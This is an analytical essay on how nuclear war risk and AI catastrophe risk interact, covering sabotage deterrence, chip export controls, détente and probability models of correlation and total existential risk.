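The answer on visibility is the weakest. Abecassis points out that it is circular, because a state can't threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes. The answer on attribution may be right about deterrence, but it leaves out that, after an attack, a government that can't tell who wrecked its data centre may blame the wrong state.

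### Does the threat bring war closer?

An attack on a data centre could lead to an unintended nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war. If so, they would not carry out a threat to attack American data centres, and the threat would not slow American AI.

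In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks the Cold War never became a direct war between the two sides because neither could win by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to attack first.

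Better security at AI developers could make missile strikes more likely. If developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest they might, states would have only missiles with which to threaten a rival's AI project. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. They argue that frightened states would try to sabotage each other anyway, without warnings or an agreed sequence of smaller steps. They recommend talks about which projects each side would find intolerable, and inspections once states will accept them.

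The two sides are comparing MAIM with different alternatives. An orderly system of threats might lower both the nuclear risk and the AI risk if it replaced an unrestrained race in which both governments expect the winner to rule the world. But neither government now treats a large training run as an act of war, and teaching them to do so would probably raise the nuclear risk compared with the present competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't tell whether deterrence or racing would be more likely to lead to nuclear escalation. They expect any slowdown to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary.

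### Enforcing a treaty by force

A treaty against dangerous AI could also be enforced by the threat of attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI. Abecassis quotes his demand that the signatories "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would prevent large training runs.

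This follows from his beliefs that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that accepting a small chance of nuclear war is reasonable if it prevents that. Someone who puts the danger from a single project at 1% has far less reason to risk nuclear war, especially if the owners could rebuild the data centre elsewhere.

A treaty has some advantages over MAIM. States would agree beforehand on what is forbidden, inspectors could look for violations, and an attack would enforce a common rule instead of protecting one country's lead. But bombing can strengthen the programme it targets. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011).

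The nuclear risk of a strike depends more on its target than on its legal form. A coalition that included the United States and China could probably bomb a data centre in a small country without starting a nuclear war. Bombing one in the United States or China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, would be much more likely to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement on major powers and take severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions would be less likely to lead to war, but they might not stop a government that expected to dominate the world.

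### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. But DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones a few months later, and in 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind.

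Slower Chinese progress has a limited effect on AI risk because it does not slow the American companies in the lead, which could still lose control of their own systems. A longer American lead would help only if developers used the extra time for safety. Export controls may also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make it harder to track where chips go.

The controls could increase the risk of war most over Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. When Chinese firms could buy these chips, a war that ruined TSMC's factories would have hurt China as well as the United States. The controls stop TSMC from making many chips for Chinese customers, so China now has less to lose from such a war. If China's leaders also believed that advanced chips were giving the United States a decisive military lead, they would have a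 motive for preventive war.

The best-known precedent is the United States' freeze of Japan's assets in July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The freeze in effect cut off about four-fifths of Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy had reserves for less than two years. Japan's leaders chose to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies while they still could, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues more generally that states that depend on trade become dangerous when they expect to lose it.

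China needs foreign chips less urgently than Japan needed oil, because China can run its armed forces on chips it makes itself, while Japan's ships could not sail without fuel. Seizing TSMC would not solve China's chip shortage, since the company's factories need foreign machines, parts and engineers. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the controls, and its main response to them so far has been economic. In December 2024, a day after Washington widened its restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The controls have probably made relations worse, but there is little evidence that they have made an invasion much more likely.

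Chip controls can target groups other than great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, want to track chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Such a policy could lower AI risk with little effect on the chance of nuclear war, and China might even support it.

### Détente

Better relations between the United States and China could lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe and raise the risk of AI catastrophe. War would become less likely, but the two governments might also relax their limits on chips, investment and visiting researchers. Developers in both countries would then have larger markets and more ideas to draw on, so advanced AI might arrive sooner.

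In 1972, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding tiny, precise ball bearings. The US government had blocked a smaller sale a decade earlier. Critics later claimed the bearings had made Soviet missiles more accurate, though others thought the Soviet Union could have managed without them. Détente loosened export controls, but nobody showed how much difference this made to the weapons.

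Some proposals would lower the risk of war without slowing AI. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and would disperse and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. If MAIM could slow AI, either plan would give up that benefit in return for a lower risk of war.

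Mazarr does not think he is giving up much. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, so no single moment would justify an attack. His plan also includes work on alignment and control. If AI research suddenly accelerated instead, the plan would offer no way to stop it.

But détente also weakens the reasons for neglecting safety. In the Armstrong model, teams take more precautions when losing matters less to them. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an agreement to delay dangerous technologies may require friendly relations between the great powers. The United States already has most of the chips and money it needs, so access to China would probably speed up the leading developers only a little. On balance, détente seems more likely to lower AI risk than to raise it, unless governments use it to expand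 trade without discussing safety.

### A war that destroys the chip industry

A nuclear war could delay AI by destroying the factories that supply it. The industry depends on a few places that would be hard to replace, such as TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It also needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, with parts from hundreds of suppliers. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could already block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. An all-out nuclear exchange would also kill many of the people who know how to rebuild the factories.

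A conventional war over Taiwan might have part of this effect without being a nuclear catastrophe. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat was meant to deter an invasion, but carrying it out would cut off most of the world's advanced chips.

The delay from a conventional war could be fairly short. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them. Chipmakers can also adapt to smaller shocks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two companies that supplied about half of the world's neon for chipmaking, but chip factories kept running on stored gas and neon from other suppliers. Losing Taiwan would be far worse than losing those two companies, so this is only weak evidence of how quickly the industry would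 recover.

McAleese warns that war could make AI more dangerous by ending cooperation and encouraging governments to develop new technology recklessly. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, and much of its western territory was in ruins. It still tested an atomic bomb in 1949 because its leaders would not accept an American monopoly. The survivors of a nuclear war might likewise pursue advanced AI to recover faster or to protect themselves from another attack.

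People who had just seen a nuclear war kill hundreds of millions might instead become more cautious, and much less willing to take risks with another technology. Nobody has seen the aftermath of such a war, and the Soviet example shows only that hardship does not always stop a determined government.

A delay caused by war would also be less useful than one caused by a treaty. Safety researchers could keep working under a treaty, but a nuclear war would kill many of them and leave the rest with more urgent problems, so the world might be no better prepared for advanced AI when it arrived. The war would prevent an AI catastrophe for a while but might not lower its eventual probability.

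### Yearly and one-time risks

Some people hope that safe, advanced AI would help prevent nuclear war, perhaps by improving forecasts in a crisis or checking compliance with treaties. If so, delaying it would prolong exposure to nuclear risk.

McAleese uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Nuclear war is an example, because it could happen in any year that large arsenals exist. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting does not add to a step risk, and preparation can reduce it.

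Let *r* be the yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe, and let *q* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if it arrives after a delay of *T* years. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end the nuclear risk at once. The chance of escaping both catastrophes is then

(1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> × (1 − *q*)

A further year's delay raises this chance only if it lowers *q* by more than about *r* × (1 − *q*).

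McAleese guesses that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He takes his nuclear estimate from Ord, who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001% a year. By these estimates, delaying superintelligence by a year lowers AI risk roughly a thousand times as much as it raises nuclear risk.

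Much of that gap comes from Ord's narrow definition, which counts only existential catastrophes. The Belfer Center's superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2045 and its nuclear experts gave 5%, or about 0.05% and 0.25% a year. These forecasts include much smaller nuclear wars, so they are upper limits. The table shows the total risk after a ten-year delay. With no delay, the total risk is 50%.

| Yearly nuclear risk | AI risk falls by 1 point a year | AI risk falls by 0.1 points a year |
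|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Ord) | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 40.3% | 49.3% |
| 0.25% (nuclear experts) | 41.5% | 50.3% |

Delay increases the total risk only in the bottom-right cell, where nuclear risk is high and safety research achieves very little. The result therefore depends much more on what people do with the extra time than on the exact nuclear risk. McAleese thinks the best argument for haste is the risk from other new technologies, especially engineered pathogens, which he considers far more dangerous than nuclear war.

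The calculation may overstate the benefit of building AI sooner, because it assumes that safe AI would end the nuclear risk. James Fearon, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI could provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. If safe AI removed only half of the yearly risk, a year's delay would add half as much risk as the calculation assumes. Also, if one state were developing a safe AI that could disarm the others, they might attack before it was ready.

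Neither risk fits its category perfectly. Nuclear risk rises sharply in some years, such as 1962, and could do so again when superintelligence arrives. In that case, delaying superintelligence would postpone the spike in nuclear risk while also prolonging the ordinary yearly risk. AI risk may also continue after the transition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that misuse or loss of control could come long after the first AGI, with later and more powerful systems. To that extent, AI is a yearly risk too, and would remain one even if humanity survived the first superintelligence.

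### Opposite causes and prevention

Most of these mechanisms are shared causes that push, or might push, the two risks in opposite directions. The only exception is a nuclear war destroying the chip industry, which would prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Condition | Nuclear risk | AI risk | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Higher, unless they replace an all-out race | Lower for a time | Shared cause |
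| Treaty enforcement by force | Higher if the target is a nuclear power | Lower if the ban holds | Shared cause |
| Export controls aimed at China | Probably slightly higher | Uncertain | Shared cause |
| Détente | Lower | Probably lower | Shared cause, probably in the same direction |
| Later arrival of advanced AI | Higher if safe AI would prevent war | Lower if safety research continues | Shared cause |
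| Nuclear war that destroys the chip industry | Has already happened | Lower for a time | Prevention |

The correlation depends on when advanced AI arrives. A later arrival means more years of nuclear danger but perhaps a safer transition to advanced AI. Safe AI that prevented nuclear war would be a success, so it wouldn't be a case of one catastrophe preventing the other.

A government can change a shared cause before either catastrophe happens. It can choose not to threaten a rival's data centres, or it can combine export controls with talks about Taiwan, keeping some of the AI safety benefit while lowering the risk of war. Governments have no such choice when one catastrophe prevents the other, because by then hundreds of millions of people have died.

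## How strongly the two risks are correlated

A shared cause tends to make nuclear and AI catastrophe more likely to occur together, while the possibility that one prevents the other makes this less likely. Nobody has measured the net effect, but a hypothetical example can show how large a correlation a shared cause might produce.

### A running example

Suppose great-power rivalry will be either severe or mild this century, with a 50% chance of each. The table shows the probability of each catastrophe in each case. The figures are illustrative, not estimates.

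| Outcome | Severe rivalry | Mild rivalry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Both (the overlap) | 1.28% | 0.08% | 0.68% |
| At least one (total risk) | 22.72% | 5.92% | 14.32% |

The example assumes that severe rivalry quadruples both risks and that rivalry is the only connection between them. Among futures with equally severe rivalry, one catastrophe therefore doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both catastrophes under severe rivalry is then 8% × 16% = 1.28%.

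If the two catastrophes were independent overall, the chance of both would be 5% × 10% = 0.5%. It is 0.68% because a nuclear catastrophe is evidence that the rivalry was severe. Severe rivalry accounts for four-fifths of the nuclear risk, so someone who learned only that a nuclear catastrophe would happen should raise their estimate of the chance of severe rivalry from 50% to 80%. The chance of an AI catastrophe would then be 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 4% = 13.6%, up from 10%, even though the nuclear catastrophe did nothing to cause it.

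### Why the correlation is so weak

The covariance of the two catastrophes is the actual overlap minus the overlap they would have if they were independent. Let *c* be the probability of severe rivalry. Let *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> be the probabilities of nuclear catastrophe with and without it, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub> the same for AI catastrophe. The overlap is *cn*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *c*)*n*<sub>0</sub>*a*<sub>0</sub>. Subtracting the product of the two average risks leaves

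covariance = *c*(1 − *c*)(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>0</sub>)(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>0</sub>)

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.12 = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points.

The correlation coefficient puts the covariance on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals the covariance divided by √[*N*(1 − *N*)*A*(1 − *A*)], where *N* and *A* are the average nuclear and AI risks, 5% and 10%. The result is 0.0018 ÷ 0.0654, or about 0.03.

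The correlation is small, even though severe rivalry quadruples both risks, because both catastrophes are unlikely even under severe rivalry. Neither occurs in 77% of the futures with severe rivalry. The correlation would still be only 0.08 if mild rivalry carried no risk and severe rivalry carried a 10% nuclear risk and a 20% AI risk, even though ending severe rivalry would then prevent every catastrophe of both kinds.

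The factor *c*(1 − *c*) can also make the covariance small when the shared cause is strong. If severe rivalry were certain, *c* would be 1 and the covariance would be zero, because rivalry would no longer vary between futures. Both risks would still be at their highest, 8% and 16%. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that a shared cause is weak.

The ratio of the actual overlap to the overlap expected if the risks were independent is more useful for rare events. Here it is 0.68 ÷ 0.5, or 1.36. If every risk in the example were a tenth as large, the coefficient would fall to 0.003, but the ratio would still be 1.36.

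The next table varies the effect of severe rivalry while keeping the average risks at 5% and 10%.

| Effect of severe rivalry | Nuclear risk, severe and mild | AI risk, severe and mild | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples both risks | 8% and 2% | 16% and 4% | 0.68% | 0.03 |
| Raises AI risk by only half | 8% and 2% | 12% and 8% | 0.56% | 0.01 |
| Accounts for all of both risks | 10% and 0% | 20% and 0% | 1.00% | 0.08 |
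| Raises nuclear risk, lowers AI risk | 8% and 2% | 4% and 16% | 0.32% | −0.03 |

The second row may be closer to the truth than the first, since rivalry probably affects AI risk less than nuclear risk.

Correlations this small could easily be outweighed by the chance that one catastrophe prevents the other. A nuclear war that came first could stop an AI catastrophe by destroying the chip industry. In the running example, if this happened in about 28% of the futures that would otherwise contain both catastrophes, it would cancel the correlation that rivalry produces. If it happened in more, the correlation would be negative. Even the sign of the real correlation is therefore uncertain.

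### How much of the risk comes from great-power war

To replace the invented figures with real ones, researchers would need to estimate how likely severe rivalry is, and how likely each catastrophe is with and without it. The closest published estimates are about war between great powers.

In *The Precipice*, Ord asks how much of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war. His answer is "something like a tenth", according to Michael Aird's (2020) database of such estimates. Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. Wiblin and colleagues quote a similar figure from him, of more than one percentage point.

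Nuclear war can account for very little of this, because Ord gives it only 0.1 points of existential risk. The other 1.6 points must come from war making other dangers worse, such as AI and engineered pandemics. Even if all 1.6 points came through AI, avoiding war would remove only about a sixth of the 10 points that Ord gives to unaligned AI.

Clare's guess of 0.05% to 2% for war's direct damage to the long-term future would be between 0.3% and 12% of Ord's total, although they use different definitions. Aird also lists a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answers were a 4% chance that war, including civil war, would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 19% chance of extinction from any cause. The first figure is about a fifth of the second, but medians from separate questions don't have to add up.

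None of these figures measures rivalry itself. They leave out races between states that never fight, which are probably the main way rivalry affects AI risk. Ord's question also mixes causes with evidence. Someone who learned that the great powers would not fight would conclude that relations between them were probably good, and would expect less danger from AI for that reason too. His estimate of a tenth may therefore include some of the benefit of good relations as well as the benefit of avoiding war.

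The running example gives rivalry a much larger role. Total risk is 14.3% on average and 5.9% when rivalry is mild, so rivalry accounts for 59% of the average. If rivalry instead accounted for a tenth of each risk, the nuclear risk would be 5.5% with severe rivalry and 4.5% without, and the AI risk would be 11% with severe rivalry and 9% without. The overlap would then be 0.505%, and the correlation would be less than 0.001.

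### Forecasts of one catastrophe given the other

A survey could measure the correlation more directly by asking forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is if a nuclear catastrophe happens, and how likely it is if one does not. In the running example, the answers would be 13.6% and 9.8%.

Aird's list of conditional estimates has no forecast of this kind, and none of the chance of an AI catastrophe given a great-power war. He last updated it in May 2020, so newer forecasts may exist. The list does include Ord's view that a full-scale nuclear war, which he thought 5% likely in the next century, would have a 2% chance of ending human potential. It also includes a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah of a 70% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if its abilities jump suddenly.

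The forecast of a large war mentioned earlier depends on whether superintelligence arrives, not on whether it causes a catastrophe.

Even a good conditional forecast would need an explanation. One forecaster might put AI risk at 6% after a nuclear war because few chip factories would be left, while another might put it at 14% because the war would be evidence of how hostile the great powers had become. Both could still agree about how much rivalry matters. Asking them to estimate AI risk under severe rivalry, with and without a war, would help separate the effect of the war's destruction from the effect of the rivalry.

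### Tracing causes through smaller wars

Researchers can also divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and look for causes that affect several paths. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) did this for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers. They asked whether the catastrophic risk from such conflicts could be within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power war. They examined whether these conflicts make great-power war more likely, or increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism or from losing control of AI.

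They first drew a diagram of causes for each outcome, then turned it into a multiplication where the evidence allowed. For a small war that grows into a great-power war, they multiply four factors:

- the rate of smaller wars
- the chance that great powers join on opposite sides
- the chance that this creates pressure towards direct conflict
- the chance that diplomacy fails to relieve the pressure

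They then used past cases and other research to judge whether advanced AI would raise each factor. They expressed their confidence on a British intelligence scale that ties phrases such as "highly likely" to ranges of probability. These judgements cover only the direction of change, so a factor that is highly likely to rise may rise very little.

Kempkey and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support dismissing smaller conflicts as a cause of great-power war or catastrophic terrorism. They thought the link between smaller conflicts and loss of control was too speculative to put into a formula. They did not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they could not say whether the risk from smaller conflicts is within a factor of ten of it. They also gave no overall figure for risk.

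Dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the superpowers, which is a difficulty for their argument. They attribute this to crisis management rather than to a low level of danger. As evidence of the danger, they cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. The commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41% of those cases. This shows that confrontations often escalated, but not that they came close to nuclear war.

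Five variables recur across their routes to catastrophe. Their own table of these variables covers only the two models of great-power war, so the last column below draws on what they write about terrorism and loss of control.

| Variable | Effect on great-power war | Possible effect on AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | False information makes it harder to negotiate in a crisis | Outsiders may not notice a dangerous AI system in a war zone |
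| Time for decisions | Automated systems leave less time for human judgement | Armies deploy AI before making it safe |
| Great powers' perception of threats | Fear of losing influence draws them into smaller wars | Leaders give AI systems more access and autonomy |
| Spread of capabilities | New weapons shift the military balance | Terrorists or weak states obtain dangerous systems |
| Erosion of norms | Intervention and the use of force become more acceptable | Giving AI weapons to armed groups becomes more acceptable |

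If these variables affect both catastrophes, they are shared causes too, and US-China rivalry is only part of what connects the risks. But the last column is supported mostly by argument. The paper's clearest example of military skill spreading is the rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and the skill that has spread so far is human rather than AI.

Kempkey and colleagues warn that their method may count common causes more than once, particularly the spread of AI capabilities. They treat the routes to catastrophe as separate and do not model how the routes interact. Suppose a leaked AI system has a 30% chance of reaching a terrorist group, and could then train the group's members or plan its attack. Treating training and planning as independent routes, each with a 30% chance of being open, would give a 51% chance that at least one is open. The true chance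 is 30%, because both routes depend on the system reaching the group.

Combining separately estimated causes as if they were independent can also make a risk look smaller than it is. If the group needed both the training and the plan, assuming independence would give a 9% chance of getting both, but the true chance would still be 30%.

### Correlated opinions

Surveys show a correlation between forecasters' opinions of the two risks, which is different from a correlation between the events themselves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters predicted various global risks. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological dangers. However, people who are pessimistic about both AI and nuclear risk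 may not expect the two catastrophes to happen in the same futures.

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of nuclear catastrophe at 1% and of AI catastrophe at 2%, and another puts them at 9% and 18%. Across the two forecasters, the estimates for the two risks are perfectly correlated, yet each forecaster may believe that the two events are independent.

The difference is less clear for a reader who can't tell which forecaster is right. If she gives each an even chance, her own estimates are 5% and 10%. Her probability of both catastrophes is the average of 1% × 2% and 9% × 18%, which is 0.82%, compared with 0.5% if she multiplied her own estimates. Her correlation is therefore 0.05. The same covariance formula applies, with "the pessimist is right" in place of severe rivalry. But no government can change whether the pessimist is right, so this correlation is no reason for one to try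 to reduce rivalry.

General pessimism could have many sources. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes these dangers seriously, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on the announcement. The way people express probabilities may also matter. Another commenter points out that members of the public estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less.

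It is hard to tell whose pessimism is justified. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute) found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute) covers a later project in which AI sceptics and people more worried about AI gave estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe that were about 20 percentage points apart. The most useful near-term question would have narrowed that gap by only about one point.

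To measure the correlation between the two events with a survey, researchers would have to ask each respondent for the chance that both catastrophes happen, and compare it with the product of that person's two separate estimates.

### Miller's argument about two dangers

James Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that evidence for two dangers can be better news than evidence for one if the two can't both be real. He applies this to unfriendly AI and the "great filter", an obstacle that may stop civilisations from spreading through space and so explain why humans see no sign of any others. The two conflict because an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space, so it would not explain why space looks empty.

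Miller builds Bayesian models, which update probabilities based on evidence, for a case in which humanity faces at most one of the two dangers. He concludes that people with convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly be more optimistic about survival than people with convincing evidence for only one.

A made-up example shows how this could be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only the AI danger is real, a 10% chance that only the filter danger is real, and an 80% chance that neither is. Sound research reports a danger only if it is real, while faulty research always reports both. If research reports just one danger, it must be sound, so that danger is certainly real. If it reports both, it must be faulty and gives no information, so the chance that neither danger is real is still 80%.

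The conclusion depends on the two reports sharing a source of error. Suppose instead that two separate teams each study one danger, and each has a 90% chance of reporting its danger if it is real and a 10% chance if it is not. The chance that neither danger is real is 44% after one alarming report, before the other team has finished, and 31% after two. The second report now makes it more likely that one of the dangers is real, even though they can't both be.

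Nuclear war and AI catastrophe do not exclude each other in the way Miller's dangers do. The world can have large arsenals and reckless AI developers at the same time, and the shared causes make that combination more likely. A nuclear war might prevent a later AI catastrophe, but evidence that nuclear war is likely is not evidence that AI is safe. In the running example, learning that rivalry is severe raises the estimated nuclear risk from 5% to 8% and the estimated AI risk from 10% to 16%.

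Miller's optimism also comes from what the evidence implies, not from negative correlation itself. If the separate risks stayed at 5% and 10% but the two catastrophes could never both happen, total risk would be 15%, slightly more than the 14.3% in the running example.

His argument is more relevant to the correlated opinions in the tournament. A forecaster who is alarmed about AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens may have recognized several real dangers, or may exaggerate all three because of a single habit of thought.

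## The value of acting when either catastrophe would be final

Humanity can go extinct only once. If a nuclear war killed everyone in 2050, earlier work to stop an AI system from doing the same in 2070 would have saved nobody. If both catastrophes would be final in this way, the value of working to prevent one depends on how much that work lowers total risk, the probability that at least one of them happens.

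Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so treating a nuclear catastrophe as final is accurate only in the worst cases. For those cases, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) reason in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* that once one catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which others happen too.

Total risk does not account for differences in severity between catastrophes or for the potential benefits of AI. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Total existential risk* notes that a permanent collapse of civilisation may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, though either is incalculably worse than a world that fulfils its potential. It adds that AI could bring humanity closer to that potential as well as endanger it. A permanent ban on advanced AI might therefore lower total risk and still sacrifice large benefits.

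### How the two risks add up

In the running example, nuclear catastrophe has an average probability of 5% and AI catastrophe 10%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 contain a nuclear catastrophe and 100 an AI catastrophe. Adding these gives 150, but any future with both then counts twice. The correct sum is

total risk = nuclear risk + AI risk − overlap

Two final catastrophes can't both happen, because the first would leave nothing for the second to destroy. The overlap between the two risks therefore consists of futures in which each catastrophe would happen if the other did not.

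The overlap can't be more than 5%, because only 5% of futures contain a nuclear catastrophe. Total risk is therefore between 10% and 15%. If someone ended all nuclear risk and the AI risk stayed the same, total risk would be 10%. The reduction would equal the nuclear risk minus the overlap, so it would be between 0 and 5 percentage points.

| How often the catastrophes coincide | Overlap | Total risk | Gain from ending nuclear risk | Gain from ending AI risk |
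|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 15% | 5 points | 10 points |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.5% | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 9.5 points |
| As in the running example | 0.68% | 14.32% | 4.32 points | 9.32 points |
| As often as possible | 5% | 10% | 0 points | 5 points |

Positive correlation lowers total risk because the two catastrophes occur in the same futures more often. It also lowers the value of acting on one risk alone, since AI is more likely to destroy a world saved from nuclear war. In the running example, a future with a nuclear catastrophe has a 13.6% chance of also containing an AI catastrophe. Ending nuclear risk would therefore save only 86.4% of those futures, reducing total risk by 4.32 percentage points instead of 5. If the two risks were independent, it would save 90% of them.

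### Ending severe rivalry

If diplomacy made the rivalry in the running example mild in every future, total risk would fall by 8.4 percentage points, from 14.3% to 5.9%.

Simply adding the two reductions in risk gives a different answer. Nuclear risk falls 3 points, from 5% to 2%, and AI risk falls 6 points, from 10% to 4%, for a total of 9 points. This total is 0.6 points too high because the chance of both catastrophes happening falls from 0.68% to 0.08%, and the sum counts that reduction twice.

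Adding up the benefits of separate programmes can also understate what they achieve together. Suppose one programme removes only rivalry's effect on nuclear risk, so that this risk is 2% however severe the rivalry is. On its own, it lowers total risk by 2.52 percentage points. A similar programme for AI lowers total risk by 5.52 points. The sum is 8.04 points, but running both programmes lowers the risk by 8.4 points because each makes the other more useful. In some cases where the nuclear programme prevents a war, the world survives only if the AI programme is also running.

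Adding the reductions in each catastrophe's probability therefore overstates the benefit of addressing a shared cause, while adding the reductions in total risk that each programme would achieve alone understates it. In this example, both errors are under 10%.

### When both risks are high

The errors grow quickly as the risks rise. The next table repeats the calculation twice, first with every probability of catastrophe five times higher, then with the original nuclear figures but the AI figures reversed, so that severe rivalry makes an AI catastrophe less likely. The chance of severe rivalry stays at 50%.

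| | Running example | Five times higher | AI figures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk, severe and mild rivalry | 8% and 2% | 40% and 10% | 8% and 2% |
| AI risk, severe and mild rivalry | 16% and 4% | 80% and 20% | 4% and 16% |
| Total risk | 14.3% | 58% | 14.7% |
| Sum of changes in the separate risks if severe rivalry ends | −9 points | −45 points | +3 points |
| True change in total risk if severe rivalry ends | −8.4 points | −30 points | +3 points |
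| Gain from ending nuclear risk alone | 4.3 points | 8 points | 4.7 points |
| Gain from ending AI risk alone | 9.3 points | 33 points | 9.7 points |

With the higher figures, adding the separate benefits gives 45 percentage points, but the true gain is 30. Ending nuclear risk removes a 25% chance of catastrophe but lowers total risk by only 8 points, because an AI catastrophe would still occur in 68% of the cases where nuclear war was prevented.

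It also matters which nuclear wars a policy prevents. When rivalry is severe, AI destroys 80% of the worlds that avoid nuclear war, so lowering nuclear risk by one percentage point in those futures lowers their total risk by only 0.2 points. When rivalry is mild, the same improvement lowers total risk by 0.8 points. In the original example, the figures are 0.84 and 0.96, so the difference hardly matters.

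This implies that people who are very pessimistic about AI should expect nuclear work to reduce total risk very little. Someone who thinks AI has a 99% chance of causing a final catastrophe, whatever happens with nuclear weapons, should expect that ending a 5% nuclear risk would lower total risk by only 0.05 percentage points. If AI risk fell to 80%, the same person would value nuclear work twenty times as much.

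### When rivalry makes AI safer

With the AI figures reversed, ending severe rivalry raises total risk by 3 points, because nuclear risk falls by 3 points, AI risk rises by 6, and the overlap stays the same. Something like this might be true if hostile governments' threats to sabotage each other were holding back dangerous AI projects.

The two catastrophes are now negatively correlated, so acting on either risk separately achieves slightly more than it would if they were independent. Ending nuclear risk is worth 4.7 points instead of 4.5, because a world saved from nuclear war is more likely than average to have relatively safe AI.

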